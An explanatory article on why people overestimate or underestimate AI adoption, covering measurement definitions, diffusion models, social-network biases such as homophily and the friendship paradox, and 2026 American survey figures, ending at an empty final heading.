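# Overestimation of AI adoption: social circles, early adopters and the survey evidence

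## What counts as using AI, and how use is measured

Overestimation of AI adoption is the belief that more people use artificial intelligence (AI) than really do. Heavy users of chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are often suspected of this, because their friends and colleagues tend to use the same tools and they can easily mistake that circle for a representative sample. People also underestimate adoption. Showing that either belief is wrong requires a measured figure, but the measured figures differ widely. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* collects estimates of the share of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9 percent to 78 percent.

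People who say "everyone uses AI now" usually mean that nearly everyone in some group uses it in some sense. Nobody can check that claim until the speaker specifies the group, what counts as use, and the period. An adoption rate is the share of a stated group (adults, workers, firms) that uses AI by a stated definition in a stated period.

### Who, what and when

Ever-use means having used a tool at least once, however long ago. Regular use means using it at or above a stated frequency, such as weekly or daily. Intensity of use is how often, for how long or for how many tasks someone uses AI. Two workers can both be daily users even if one asks a chatbot for a synonym and the other has it do most of the day's programming.

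People also use AI without choosing to. Search engines show AI-written summaries above their results, and specialised office software often contains machine learning that its users do not notice. Workers who are unaware of this will answer "no" to a survey question about AI use, and Goldschlag warns that surveys may therefore understate how far the technology has spread. Whoever publishes an adoption rate has to decide whether to count these workers, because the answer depends on how use is defined.

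In an invented town of 100 adults, ten use a chatbot every day and another 15 use one every week but not every day. Forty tried one once or twice last year and never went back. Twenty have never opened a chatbot but read an AI-written summary above their search results last week. The remaining 15 have done none of these things. Three newspapers could correctly report three different figures for how many adults in the town use AI.

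| Headline | What counts as use | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most people here have used AI | Any contact at any time, search summaries included | 85 percent |
| One person in four uses AI | A chatbot, at least weekly | 25 percent |
| Few people use AI | A chatbot, daily | 10 percent |

The share of people who have ever used AI drops from 85 to 65 percent if search summaries are excluded. Two people who agree about what each resident of a town does could still disagree about whether everyone there uses AI, because one has the 85 percent figure in mind and the other has the 10 percent figure.

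The rate changes again when a survey counts businesses instead of people. Suppose 60 of the 100 people have jobs, 40 at one large company and 20 at ten two-person shops. If the large company and one shop use AI, then 2 of the 11 businesses use it, or 18 percent. But 42 of the 60 workers, or 70 percent, work for a business that uses it. The 70 percent figure is weighted by employment, meaning each business counts in proportion to its number of employees.

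Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that at the end of 2025 about 18 percent of American firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) at work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted AI in some form. These figures are compatible because firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce, and they are also the most likely to adopt AI. Allen treats the 78 percent as an upper bound on access to AI at work because it includes people who never use the tools their employer has bought.

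The period a survey asks about can greatly affect its result, because many people use AI irregularly. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 25% chance of using a chatbot in any given week. About 25 of them will have used one in the past week, about 68 in the past four weeks (100 × (1 − 0.75⁴)), and about 98 in the past three months. A poll about the past three months can therefore find about four times as many users as a poll about the past week, even if nobody's habits have changed.

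### The instruments and their errors

Most adoption rates come from surveys, which rely on respondents remembering what they did. A two-minute exchange with a chatbot three weeks ago is easy to forget or misdate. What people understand by "AI" also shifts as the technology changes, so the same question may not measure the same thing two years running. Some respondents also give the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one. This tendency, called social desirability bias, can push reported AI use up or down. Allen suggests that employees and company representatives may have been reluctant to admit to using AI in the first years of chatbots, when companies worried about security, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it as a sign of efficiency. Nobody has established how large the effect is.

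Surveys of firms have a different weakness, which is that one person answers for everyone. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 10 to 11 percent of respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Those answers do little harm, but a mistaken "no" from someone whose colleagues use chatbots without telling anyone is harder to detect. Early workplace surveys found a fair amount of such hidden use, though Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap between surveys, given how many executives now report adoption. Some researchers prefer to survey executives because a junior employee may end up filling in a government form, but Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about whether executives know better. Choosing a different respondent also can't correct for firm size. A company with 10,000 employees is far more likely than a company with three to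 have at least one person using AI, so a "yes" from the larger company may be very weak evidence that a typical employee there uses it.

Telemetry, meaning usage data that devices or software record automatically, avoids the errors that arise when people misremember their use or misreport it to look good. It is the best source on intensity of use because it records what people did and how often, but its coverage is limited, since a chatbot's developer has data only on its own chatbot. Payment records also have limited coverage. Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, publishes the share of its customers that pay for AI services. In February 2026 that share was 48 percent, while the Census Bureau's figure for American businesses was about 18 percent. Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses, and Goldschlag argues that their records cannot reveal national adoption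 trends without reweighting. Payment records also leave out anyone who uses a free version.

AI companies publish their own user counts, and these are the numbers most people have heard. Deloitte, the consulting firm, took the 800 million weekly users of one leading AI tool to be "roughly 10% of the planet's population". That is correct if each user counted is a different person. But someone with a work account and a private account may be counted twice, a family that shares a login is counted once, and an account may belong to a program. The count can therefore be too high or too low, and outsiders can seldom tell by how much.

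The most suitable evidence for a claim about "everyone" is a survey of a representative sample of adults that specifies how often they use AI. Such surveys have faults, but unlike a company's count of its own users, they include people who do not use AI.

### The diffusion curve

Any adoption rate is also a snapshot of something that moves. Researchers call the spread of a new product or practice through a population diffusion, and when they plot the cumulative share of adopters against time they usually get a stretched S: a slow start, a steep middle, a levelling off. The simplest formula for it is the logistic curve,

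$$F(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

where $F(t)$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling (the share that will ever adopt), $t_0$ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and $r$ sets the speed. The curve follows from one assumption, that people adopt after contact with people who already have:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = rF\left(1 - \frac{F}{K}\right)$$

Adoption grows fastest in the middle of the curve, because there are few users to spread the habit at the start and few people left to persuade at the end. With $r = 1$ per year and a ceiling of 100 percent, adoption takes 2.4 years to rise from 1 to 10 percent and another 2.2 to reach 50 percent. A modest head start can therefore produce a large gap. If one professional circle runs three years ahead of everyone else on this curve, 90 percent of the circle will have adopted AI when 31 percent of the rest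 of the population has.

The logistic has an obvious hole: with no users at all, nothing ever starts. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, filled it in 1969 by adding people who adopt because of advertising or news. Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990), in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, give the equation as

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

with $F$ now the share of eventual adopters, $p$ the strength of outside influence and $q$ the strength of influence from existing users. Set $p$ to zero and the logistic returns. Real products can spend years at the bottom of the curve. Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, cite a study of 31 successful American product categories in which rapid growth began, on average, when only 1.7 percent of the potential market had bought.

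Much of the early evidence came from farms. For *The Adoption of Two Farm Practices in a Central Iowa Community*, Beal and Rogers (1960) interviewed 148 farmers in 1955 about a weed spray and an antibiotic feed for hogs, asking when they had first heard of each, first tried it and decided to keep using it. All the resulting curves were roughly S-shaped. The spray results also show that the measured level of use depends heavily on how use is defined. By the end of 1950, 91 percent of the farmers who eventually adopted the spray had heard of it, 67 percent had tried it and 60 percent had adopted it, which Beal and Rogers defined as continued use. Among all 148 farmers, including those who never adopted it, 53 percent had done so by then.

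Chatbots complicate this further because people can stop using them at any time. Muller and Peres observe that most diffusion researchers have treated services like durable goods and ignored the customers who leave. When people stop using chatbots, a curve of weekly use can fall, but a curve of the number who have ever used one cannot.

### Early adopters and the mainstream

Everett Rogers, one of the two Iowa researchers, later popularized a division of adopters into five groups by when they adopt. The first 2.5 percent are innovators, the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, the next 34 percent are the early majority, the next 34 percent are the late majority, and the last 16 percent are laggards. People loosely call the two majorities the mainstream.

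These shares come from a convention for dividing up a bell curve, not from a study of a particular technology. If the number of new adopters per year follows a normal distribution, about 2.5 percent of adopters fall more than two standard deviations before the average date, about 13.5 percent fall between two and one before it, and 34 percent fall within one standard deviation before it, with another 34 percent within one after it. Beal and Rogers said the division only served to make diffusion easier to understand and compared it to sorting people into social classes. The farmers they studied did not fit it neatly. Of those who adopted the weed spray, 43 percent landed in the late majority and 21 percent in the early majority, partly because the farmers could date their decisions only to the nearest year. Mahajan and colleagues objected that Rogers had given no reason why the groups should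 be the same size for every product. The curve also doesn't have to be symmetrical. Where a few people have very many contacts and most have few, most adopters, in some cases up to 75 percent, arrive after sales have peaked, according to work by Dover, Goldenberg and Shapira that Muller and Peres cite.

Rogers's shares are percentages of the people who eventually adopt, a total that nobody knows while a technology is still spreading, so a current adoption rate does not reliably show which group AI has reached. If only 60 percent of adults ever adopt chatbots, the early adopters will be about 8 percent of adults. The definition of use also matters. According to figures in Allen, 41 percent of American workers in late 2025 used generative AI at work at all, and 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. Even if every worker eventually adopts, AI has reached well into the early majority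 by the first measure but only the early adopters by the second.

Geoffrey Moore's marketing book *Crossing the Chasm*, first published in 1991, added the claim that the passage from early adopters to the mainstream is not smooth. Moore describes a gap between an early market "dominated by a few visionary customers" and a mainstream market of pragmatists, and says many high-technology products fail in it. The idea caught on widely among marketers, but the evidence for it is more modest. In *Blazing Saddles* (2006), Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues looked for a "saddle", a dip in sales after the first surge, in seven product categories. They found a clear one lasting at least a year in all but mobile phones. Their model of two markets with little communication between them accounted for the dip in four categories, including personal computers and video recorders, but produced only a delay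 for CD players and answering machines. All seven products eventually succeeded, so they cannot show how often a product enters the gap and never recovers. A recession or the arrival of a newer technology can also reduce sales.

In three-quarters of the cases that Muller and Yogev (2006) examined, mainstream buyers took five to ten years to become the majority. If the early and mainstream markets communicate as little as the model assumes, early adopters hear mostly from one another during those years.

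## How a circle of acquaintances misrepresents the wider population

Few people have looked up an adoption rate, so when someone asks them how many people use AI, they guess from the people they know. Psychologists call this social sampling. It can make AI use look either rarer or more common than it is, and it can mislead people who have never opened a chatbot as well as early adopters.

### Guessing from the people one knows

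Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp tested the idea on a representative panel of Dutch residents in *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments* (2012). In the first round, 1,646 people answered questions about ten characteristics of their own lives, such as household income and number of friends. For each characteristic, they also estimated what percentage of Dutch adults fell into each of seven levels. Three months later, 1,416 of them estimated the same percentages for their own social contacts, meaning adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

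The panel's own answers supplied the true figures. On most characteristics where the majority of Dutch people were doing well, the people doing badly made the largest errors. They tended to know others in the same position, and they overestimated how common that position was in the country. The researchers expressed social sampling as a formula:

$$E_i = s\,(C_i - \bar{C}) + \bar{C}$$

Here $C_i$ is the percentage of a person's circle at level $i$, and $E_i$ is the percentage the person should guess for the whole country. $\bar{C}$ is the average across levels, which is 14.3 percent (100/7) when there are seven levels. The number $s$, which the researchers set at 0.5, pulls every guess towards an even spread. Someone with 10 percent of their circle at the lowest income level should therefore guess about 12 percent for the country. People may smooth their guesses like this because their memory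 is noisy, or because they know that friends resemble one another and make some allowance for it.

In a rival account, people have an unbiased picture of the population and report it with random error. Social sampling predicted badly-off people's guesses better than this account on all ten characteristics, and well-off people's guesses better on seven of them.

The smoothing could substantially affect estimates of AI use. With only two levels, user and non-user, an even spread puts 50 percent in each, so a person whose circle contains 20 percent users would guess 35 percent. This is an extrapolation, because the Dutch survey used seven levels throughout. If it holds, people will tend to overestimate how common a habit is when most of their acquaintances don't have it.

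### The false consensus effect

People can also treat their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else's. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, showed that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who choose otherwise do. In the first of their four studies of Stanford University undergraduates, 320 students each read one of four stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed remark in a television advertisement. The students estimated how many of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice.

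The researchers also asked 104 students to imagine that an experimenter wanted them to walk around campus for half an hour in a sandwich board reading "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". They then put the request to another 80 students, who believed it was real.

| Choice | Share who made it | Average estimate by those who made it | Average estimate by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66 percent | 76 percent | 57 percent |
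| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80 percent | 67 percent | 46 percent |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 46 percent | 72 percent | 52 percent |
| Wear the sandwich board (imagined request) | 52 percent | 61 percent | 30 percent |
| Wear the sandwich board (real request) | 60 percent | 62 percent | 33 percent |

The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, and either group can guess too high or too low. The students who preferred to write alone underestimated how common their preference was by 13 points, but still gave a higher figure than the students who preferred a group. On the question about the fine, both groups overestimated how many people would pay it. Chatbot users can therefore show false consensus while underestimating AI adoption, as long as non-users underestimate it more.

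In the remaining study, 80 students placed themselves in one of two categories on each of 34 items and estimated how many college students belonged to each category. On 32 items, students gave higher estimates for a category if they belonged to it, but the size of the difference varied a lot. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63 percent of college students expected the same, while those who did not expect it estimated 35 percent. For everyday activities, such as watching television and playing tennis, no difference was statistically significant. Using a chatbot is more like these activities than like holding an opinion about the Supreme Court, so these results alone give little reason to expect a large effect for AI.

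Psychologists have explained false consensus by wishful thinking, by the comfort of having company, and by the ease with which people recall reasons for their own choices. False consensus may also result from sound reasoning. Someone who knows nothing else about a population can sensibly count themselves as one observation, and if their friends mostly behave as they do, they have more observations pointing the same way.

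### Homophily

Homophily is the tendency of people to know others who resemble them. Suppose that a share $p$ of adults uses AI and that everyone has the same number of ties. Each person reserves a share $h$ of those ties for their own kind (users for users, non-users for non-users) and forms the rest at random. The share of AI users among a person's acquaintances is then

$$\text{for users: } h + (1-h)p \qquad\qquad \text{for non-users: } (1-h)p$$

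If 30 percent of adults use AI and $h$ is 0.5, users find that 65 percent of their acquaintances use it, while non-users find that 15 percent do. Both groups describe their own circles correctly, but both will be far off if they assume the whole country is like their circle. The gap between the two percentages always equals $h$, however many people use AI. If only 10 percent of adults used AI, most of a user's acquaintances (55 percent) would still use it, compared with 5 percent of a non-user's.

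The average over everyone is still correct:

$$p\,[h + (1-h)p] + (1-p)(1-h)p = hp + (1-h)p = p$$

Homophily alone makes users guess too high and non-users guess too low, and the errors cancel. In the example, the average guess is 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 15 = 30 percent, which is the true share. If a representative sample guesses too high on average, homophily can't be the whole explanation. Smoothing could be part of it. If everyone in the example moved their guess halfway towards 50 percent, users would say 57.5 percent and non-users 32.5 percent, and the average guess would be 40 percent.

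*Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 300 people, about 100 each in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Participants said whether they had attributes such as smoking, and estimated how common each was among their contacts and in their country. National surveys supplied the true rates. Where people mostly knew others like themselves, those with a minority attribute overestimated how common it was and those without it underestimated it. Where people's circles were more mixed, these biases were much weaker and sometimes reversed.

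The same person supplied both estimates, which weakens this evidence. Someone who believes that everybody smokes will probably give a high figure for both their friends and the country, regardless of how many of their friends smoke. People also overestimated very small minorities in some cases where the network model predicted underestimates. Lee and colleagues suggest that random error may be responsible, because a guess about something rare can be far too high but cannot fall below zero.

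In *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp likewise trace false consensus and its opposite, false uniqueness (thinking one's own behaviour is rarer than it is), to how ordinary thought processes interact with people's social surroundings. On this view, neither error requires vanity or poor reasoning.

### The friendship paradox

In the homophily example, everyone had the same number of ties, but some people know far more people than others. This produces the friendship paradox, in which people's acquaintances have, on average, more acquaintances than they do. Feld (1991), in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do*, illustrated it with friendships that James Coleman had recorded in 12 high schools. At one of the schools, Marketville, 146 girls named at least one friend who named them back. Of these girls, 80 had fewer friends than their friends had on average,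 41 had more, and 25 had the same number. The girls averaged 2.7 friends, while their friends averaged 3.4.

The cause is double counting. A girl with seven friends appears in seven other girls' circles, and a girl with one friend appears in only one. If person $i$ has $x_i$ ties, that person turns up as an acquaintance $x_i$ times and brings $x_i$ ties each time. The mean number of ties of an acquaintance is therefore

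$$\frac{\sum x_i^2}{\sum x_i} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean number of ties per person and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The second term is zero only if everyone has the same number of ties, and for a given mean it grows as ties become more unequal. Feld points out that college students experience classes as larger than the average class for the same reason, since more students sit in the large ones. Employment weighting relies on the same arithmetic.

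The friendship paradox distorts beliefs about AI use only if well-connected people are more or less likely than others to use AI. In a hypothetical large town, 10 percent of residents have 100 ties each, and all of them use AI. The other 90 percent have ten ties each, and a tenth of them use AI. Overall, 10 + 9 = 19 percent of residents use AI.

For every 100 residents, the ten well-connected ones have a total of 1,000 ties and the other 90 have 900. If people form ties at random, 1,000 of every 1,900 ties lead to a well-connected user, and another 90 lead to one of the nine users in the rest of the town. Together, that is 57 percent of ties, three times the true adoption rate of 19 percent. Users and non-users alike would overestimate adoption, so their errors would not cancel out.

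Feld's formula gives the same number. With a mean of 19 ties and a variance of 729, an acquaintance has 19 + 729/19 = 57.4 ties on average. The numbers match because the example sets each resident's chance of using AI at one percent per tie.

Feld also describes correcting for this by weighting each acquaintance by one divided by that person's number of ties. In the town, an acquaintance with 100 ties would count a tenth as much as one with ten, and the expected estimate would return to 19 percent. Hardly anyone could do this from memory, because they would need to know how many ties each acquaintance has.

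The result also depends on whether AI users have more ties than other people. If 19 percent of both groups used AI, 19 percent of ties would lead to a user and there would be no distortion. If AI users had fewer ties than other people, the friendship paradox would make AI use look rarer than it is.

### The majority illusion

Even in the imagined town, residents' circles would differ, and some residents would see few users. In *The "Majority Illusion" in Social Networks*, Lerman, Yan and Wu (2016) describe how something that few people do can still be done by most of the acquaintances of many people. Their example is a network of 14 members, three of whom have some trait. If the three are well placed, at least half of every other member's neighbours have the trait, but if a different three have it, this is true for none of the others.

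For someone with $k$ ties, each of which leads to an AI user with probability $a$, the chance of seeing a majority of users is

$$\sum_{n > k/2}^{k} \binom{k}{n} a^n (1-a)^{k-n}$$

In the imagined town, where $a$ is 0.574, the formula implies that about 60 percent of residents would know mostly AI users, although only 19 percent of residents use AI.

Lerman and colleagues generated networks of 10,000 members, including some in which a few members had very many ties. They gave a trait to 5 percent of the members, then moved it step by step towards the best-connected ones. In the most unequal networks, the illusion that the trait was common could affect 60 to 80 percent of members. They repeated the exercise on six real networks, including Twitter users, email at the energy company Enron, and links between political blogs. In those three, when 20 percent of members had the trait and it was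 concentrated among the well-connected, most of the neighbours of as many as 60 to 70 percent of members had it.

The illusion was weaker among physicists who write papers together, because well-connected physicists tend to work with one another. The illusion about AI could be limited in the same way if the best-connected users mainly know one another, because fewer outsiders would then know them.

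These results show what can happen in a network. The researchers assigned the traits by computer and did not ask anyone what they believed, and one of the six real networks consisted of human proteins. Much of the later work is about computation. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) describes a proof by Grandi and colleagues that it can be computationally intractable to decide whether any placement of a trait in a given network would put a given share of its members under the illusion. The proof does not show how often real people are under the illusion.

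### Who talks about AI

People mostly judge whether their acquaintances use AI by what those acquaintances mention, whereas the examples so far assume they can see it directly. A colleague who is pleased with a chatbot may talk about it, but hardly anyone mentions writing an email without AI. Suppose that 30 people in a circle of 100 use AI, and that in a given month half of the users mention using it while one non-user in 20 mentions not using it. Then 15 users and three or four non-users bring up the subject, so about 81 percent of the people who do are users.

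Lerman and colleagues call this selective disclosure, and it can also make people underestimate adoption. If employees hide their chatbot use from coworkers, as some did in the first years of chatbots, those coworkers will think AI use is rarer than it is.

Social media distorts the picture further because one person can have a huge number of followers. According to *Friendship paradox biases perceptions in directed networks*, a trait can look several times more common than it is when the people who have it also have many followers. The effect grows when those followers follow few other accounts, since each post then makes up more of what they see. An AI enthusiast with a large following would fit this description. A journalist might too, since a new use of AI is more newsworthy than an office that doesn't use it.

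People may partly correct for having an unrepresentative circle of acquaintances. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024) found in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling* that people give less weight to online contacts than to offline ones when judging how common something is. A feed full of posts about AI may therefore affect beliefs less than its contents would suggest.

### How well people know their own circles

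There is good evidence that people often judge their own circles accurately. For all ten characteristics in the Dutch survey, the average description of people's own contacts was closer to the true national distribution than the average guess about the country. For the characteristic with the largest difference, the typical error was 3 percentage points for circles and 13 for the country. Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking them how they intend to vote.

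Homophily helps to explain how people can misjudge national AI adoption while accurately reporting their friends' use. If a user reports that 65 percent of their friends use AI and a non-user reports 15 percent, neither figure is a good estimate of national adoption, but a representative sample of such reports averages out to the right figure. A pollster can therefore learn more by asking "How many of your friends use AI?" than "How many Americans use AI?", provided that people know the answer about their friends.

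That last condition is doubtful for AI. The Dutch result concerns averages, so it doesn't show that any particular person knew their friends well. Galesic and colleagues note that some characteristics are hard to observe, such as conflicts with a partner, and that people may then guess from their own position. AI use is often just as private. People who can't tell which colleagues use a chatbot may assume their colleagues behave as they do.

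Social desirability bias may also make some accurate guesses look like overestimates. *Socializing social sampling models*, which examines the limits of this approach, notes that researchers cannot rule out that people underreport undesirable behaviour. If AI users conceal their use from a survey, a guess above the survey's figure may be correct.

### What researchers have tested on AI use

The false consensus effect has the most direct support. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, surveyed 647 American adults in late 2024 and found that those who used chatbots more often gave higher estimates of how many other people used them to write messages. The correlations were 0.20 or higher. A correlation of 0.20 is modest and accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in people's estimates. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found the same tendency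 at an American college, where groups of students that used AI more also gave higher estimates of their peers' use.

Neither result distinguishes false consensus from homophily. A heavy user may give a high estimate because she reasons from her own habits or because her friends are also heavy users, and the researchers did not measure the friends' use. Zhu and Molnar's participants also thought AI use was less common among people close to them than among Americans in general. Smoothing predicts a difference in this direction when people think fewer than half of their friends have a habit.

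Separate evidence suggests that AI use clusters among people who know each other. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined which Microsoft engineers began using Copilot CLI, a tool that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. An engineer's odds of trying it were 54 percent higher if at least a quarter of the colleagues with whom they regularly exchanged code reviews had used it in the previous two weeks than if none had. If 10 percent of engineers with no such colleagues tried the tool, the higher odds would correspond to about 15 percent.

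Colleagues may have recommended the tool to one another, or teams with similar work may have found it useful at the same time. Either would make an engineer's circle a poor sample of the company. But the comparison covers only what engineers did, so it doesn't show whether those surrounded by users also overestimated use elsewhere.

Applying the friendship paradox, the majority illusion and selective disclosure to AI relies on inference from other subjects. AI users may plausibly have more acquaintances than other people, or talk about their habits more, but neither the Microsoft comparison nor the two surveys measured this. A proper test would need data on who knows whom, who uses AI, and how many others each person thinks use it.

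## The claim that everyone uses AI, tested against American surveys

In 2025 *The New York Times Magazine* introduced an issue about AI with "Everyone Is Using A.I. for Everything. Is That Bad?", an edited conversation between Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, technology journalists who host the podcast *Hard Fork*. Roose talked about people he knew, including a friend who has ChatGPT explain modern art during the morning commute and an acquaintance who began using it as her therapist after her human one doubled her rates. Peter Greene, a teacher and blogger, retells both stories in NEPC's *AI, Facing the Dark, and Human Sparknotes*, which attacks the piece. Yet he accepts the headline as a description of a "concerning state of affairs", so people who dislike AI can also have the impression that everyone uses it.

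Gabriel Weinberg disputed this claim in June 2026 in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*. He estimates that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third use it occasionally and a third never do. He suspects that journalists get a different impression because they belong to a bubble of early-adopting knowledge workers, in which he includes himself. Weinberg runs DuckDuckGo, a search company with optional AI features and its own private chatbot, so he has a commercial interest in showing that many people want less AI than his larger rivals give them. But he relies on other people's surveys, and several pollsters have since asked similar questions.

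### Half of American adults

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent surveys. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. Pew recruits most of its panel by writing to a random sample of home addresses. It interviewed 189 respondents by telephone and the rest online, then weighted the answers to match the adult population on age, education, frequency of internet use and other characteristics. The margin of sampling error is 1.6 percentage points.

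Forty-nine percent said they use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 51 percent said they do not. Twenty-four percent use one daily, 10 percent several times a week and 15 percent less often. Taken literally, the magazine's headline was still wrong about half the country months after it appeared.

Refusals and dropouts at each stage of recruitment bring the cumulative response rate of Pew's panel down to 3 percent, and the margin of error does not account for any bias this causes. Weighting can correct for having too few old people or people who rarely go online, but not for a dislike of technology that nobody measured.

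In August 2024, 33 percent of adults told Pew they had used a chatbot. The figure rose to 49 percent in 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, and asked only people who had heard of chatbots. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the like-for-like increase may well exceed 16 points. However, Pew counted the 28 percent who had heard nothing about chatbots in 2024 as non-users, and a few of them may have been using one without knowing the word, which would make the increase smaller.

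Journalists can easily lose such details. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reported that 49 percent of adults "have used" chatbots before, which sounds like the share who have ever used one. It also reported that 42 percent of chatbot users search for information with them, but that figure is the share of all adults. Among users, the share is 86 percent.

### Eight adoption rates from one month

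Three other pollsters surveyed American adults within a few weeks of Pew. YouGov (2026) asked whether people had ever used AI and whether they used it regularly. Edison Research, as reported by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), and Ipsos (2026) asked about use in the past week. Ipsos ran its poll for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* uses the same Ipsos polling series to estimate how many adults use AI at least six days a week.

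| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | What counts as use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 13–16 February | Has used AI | 63 percent |
| Edison, in PPC Land | 5–9 February | An AI platform in the past week | 52 percent |
| Ipsos | 3–6 March | An AI service in the past week | 50 percent |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | Ever uses a chatbot | 49 percent |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | A chatbot, several times a week or more | 34 percent |
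| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | A chatbot, daily | 24 percent |
| YouGov | 13–16 February | Uses AI regularly | 23 percent |
| Ipsos, in Edelman | March | AI on at least six days a week | 8 percent |

The definitions explain some of the spread, but a few rows are hard to reconcile. The share of people who had used AI in a particular week is as high as the share who told Pew they ever use a chatbot, which is odd unless nearly all chatbot users use one every week.

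The most likely explanation is the question's format. Ipsos (2026) gave its 2,021 respondents a list of services, including Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI, and asked which they had used. A list helps people remember what they have used, and it may also count people who tapped the Meta AI button in a messaging app but would not describe themselves as chatbot users.

A similar gap appears in Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), which draws on surveys by the polling firm Blue Rose Research. In November 2025, 38.9 percent of respondents said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more. But when Epoch AI worked with the same firm to ask about the past week, 59.8 percent of men and 54.4 percent of women said they had used at least one AI tool. Apart from the effect of any list of tools, a question about one week counts many irregular users who happened to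 need a chatbot that week but would not call themselves weekly users.

The difference between Pew's 24 percent and the 8 percent at the bottom of the table is more surprising, because both seem to describe daily use. Pew's respondents described their usual habit, while Ipsos's respondents reported how many days they had used AI in the past week. Someone who opens a chatbot every working day might reasonably tell Pew "about once a day" and still fall short of six days in the Ipsos survey. Others probably round up. In March 2026, a writer could therefore honestly have reported either that a quarter of Americans use AI daily or that fewer than a tenth do.

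### A third, a third and a third

Weinberg drew his thirds from several sources with different definitions of use. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank, found that 30 percent of people used tools like ChatGPT at least a few times a month and another 29 percent once a month or less. In June 2025, Datos, a company that records web browsing, found that 21 percent of desktop devices visited AI tools ten or more times a month, 17 percent visited less often and 62 percent did not visit at all. *The Argument*, an online magazine, found that most Americans use AI once a week or less. Weinberg also cites Microsoft telemetry showing that just over 30 percent of working-age Americans use AI for at least 90 minutes a month.

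His evidence on young people comes from Gallup's surveys of Generation Z, roughly those born since the late 1990s. In 2025, 79 percent used AI at all, and in 2026, 81 percent did. Those who used it only monthly or every few months made up 32 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026. Subtracting them leaves 47 percent in 2025 and 50 percent in 2026 who used AI more often than monthly.

| Source | Population | More active users | Occasional users | Everyone else |
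|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchlight | Americans | 30 percent | 29 percent | about 42 percent |
| Datos | Desktop devices | 21 percent | 17 percent | 62 percent |
| Gallup, 2026 | Generation Z | 50 percent | 31 percent | 19 percent |
| Pew | Adults | 34 percent | 15 percent | 51 percent |
| YouGov | Adults | 23 percent | 40 percent | 37 percent |

Pew's active users are those who use a chatbot several times a week or more, and YouGov's are those who use AI regularly. Only Searchlight's figures come close to equal thirds. The estimate that a third are active users is fairly close to the results for adults in general, which range from 23 to 34 percent, but the boundary between occasional users and the rest differs by 14 points. This is probably because of people who tried a chatbot and stopped. YouGov counts them as having used AI, but many of them presumably answered no when Pew asked whether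 they ever use a chatbot.

The Datos figures are the only ones in the table that do not depend on people's memory, and they show the least use. However, they cover only desktop browsing, and they count devices instead of people. They must miss a great deal of use on phones, since people downloaded the ChatGPT app 1.9 billion times in the year to September 2025, more than any other app, according to Epoch AI.

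Weinberg also claims that most people who have tried AI use it only occasionally. YouGov's figures support him, since the 23 percent who use AI regularly are little more than a third of the 63 percent who have used it. Pew's figures seem to contradict him, because 49 percent of chatbot users use one daily and another 20 percent do so several times a week, but they cover current users, while YouGov's 63 percent includes people who tried AI and lost interest. Leaving those people out raises the share of frequent users.

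### What "everything" amounts to

The second half of the headline is less accurate than the first. No more than about a quarter of adults use chatbots for any of the purposes Pew asked about, except searching for information and, among those with jobs, work. Twenty-five percent use them for fun, 24 percent to make or edit images or videos, 20 percent for medical advice and 13 percent for news. Ten percent use them for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship.

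Definitions also affect the results. In a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, 29 percent said they used AI tools or chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, compared with the 20 percent who told Pew they ever ask a chatbot for medical advice. Health information also includes recipes, exercise and the side effects of a pill, and people may think of medical advice as something narrower.

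In October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections, Pew asked another 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent were, even though a great many people wanted such information and most chatbot users use chatbots to look things up.

### The shape of the curve

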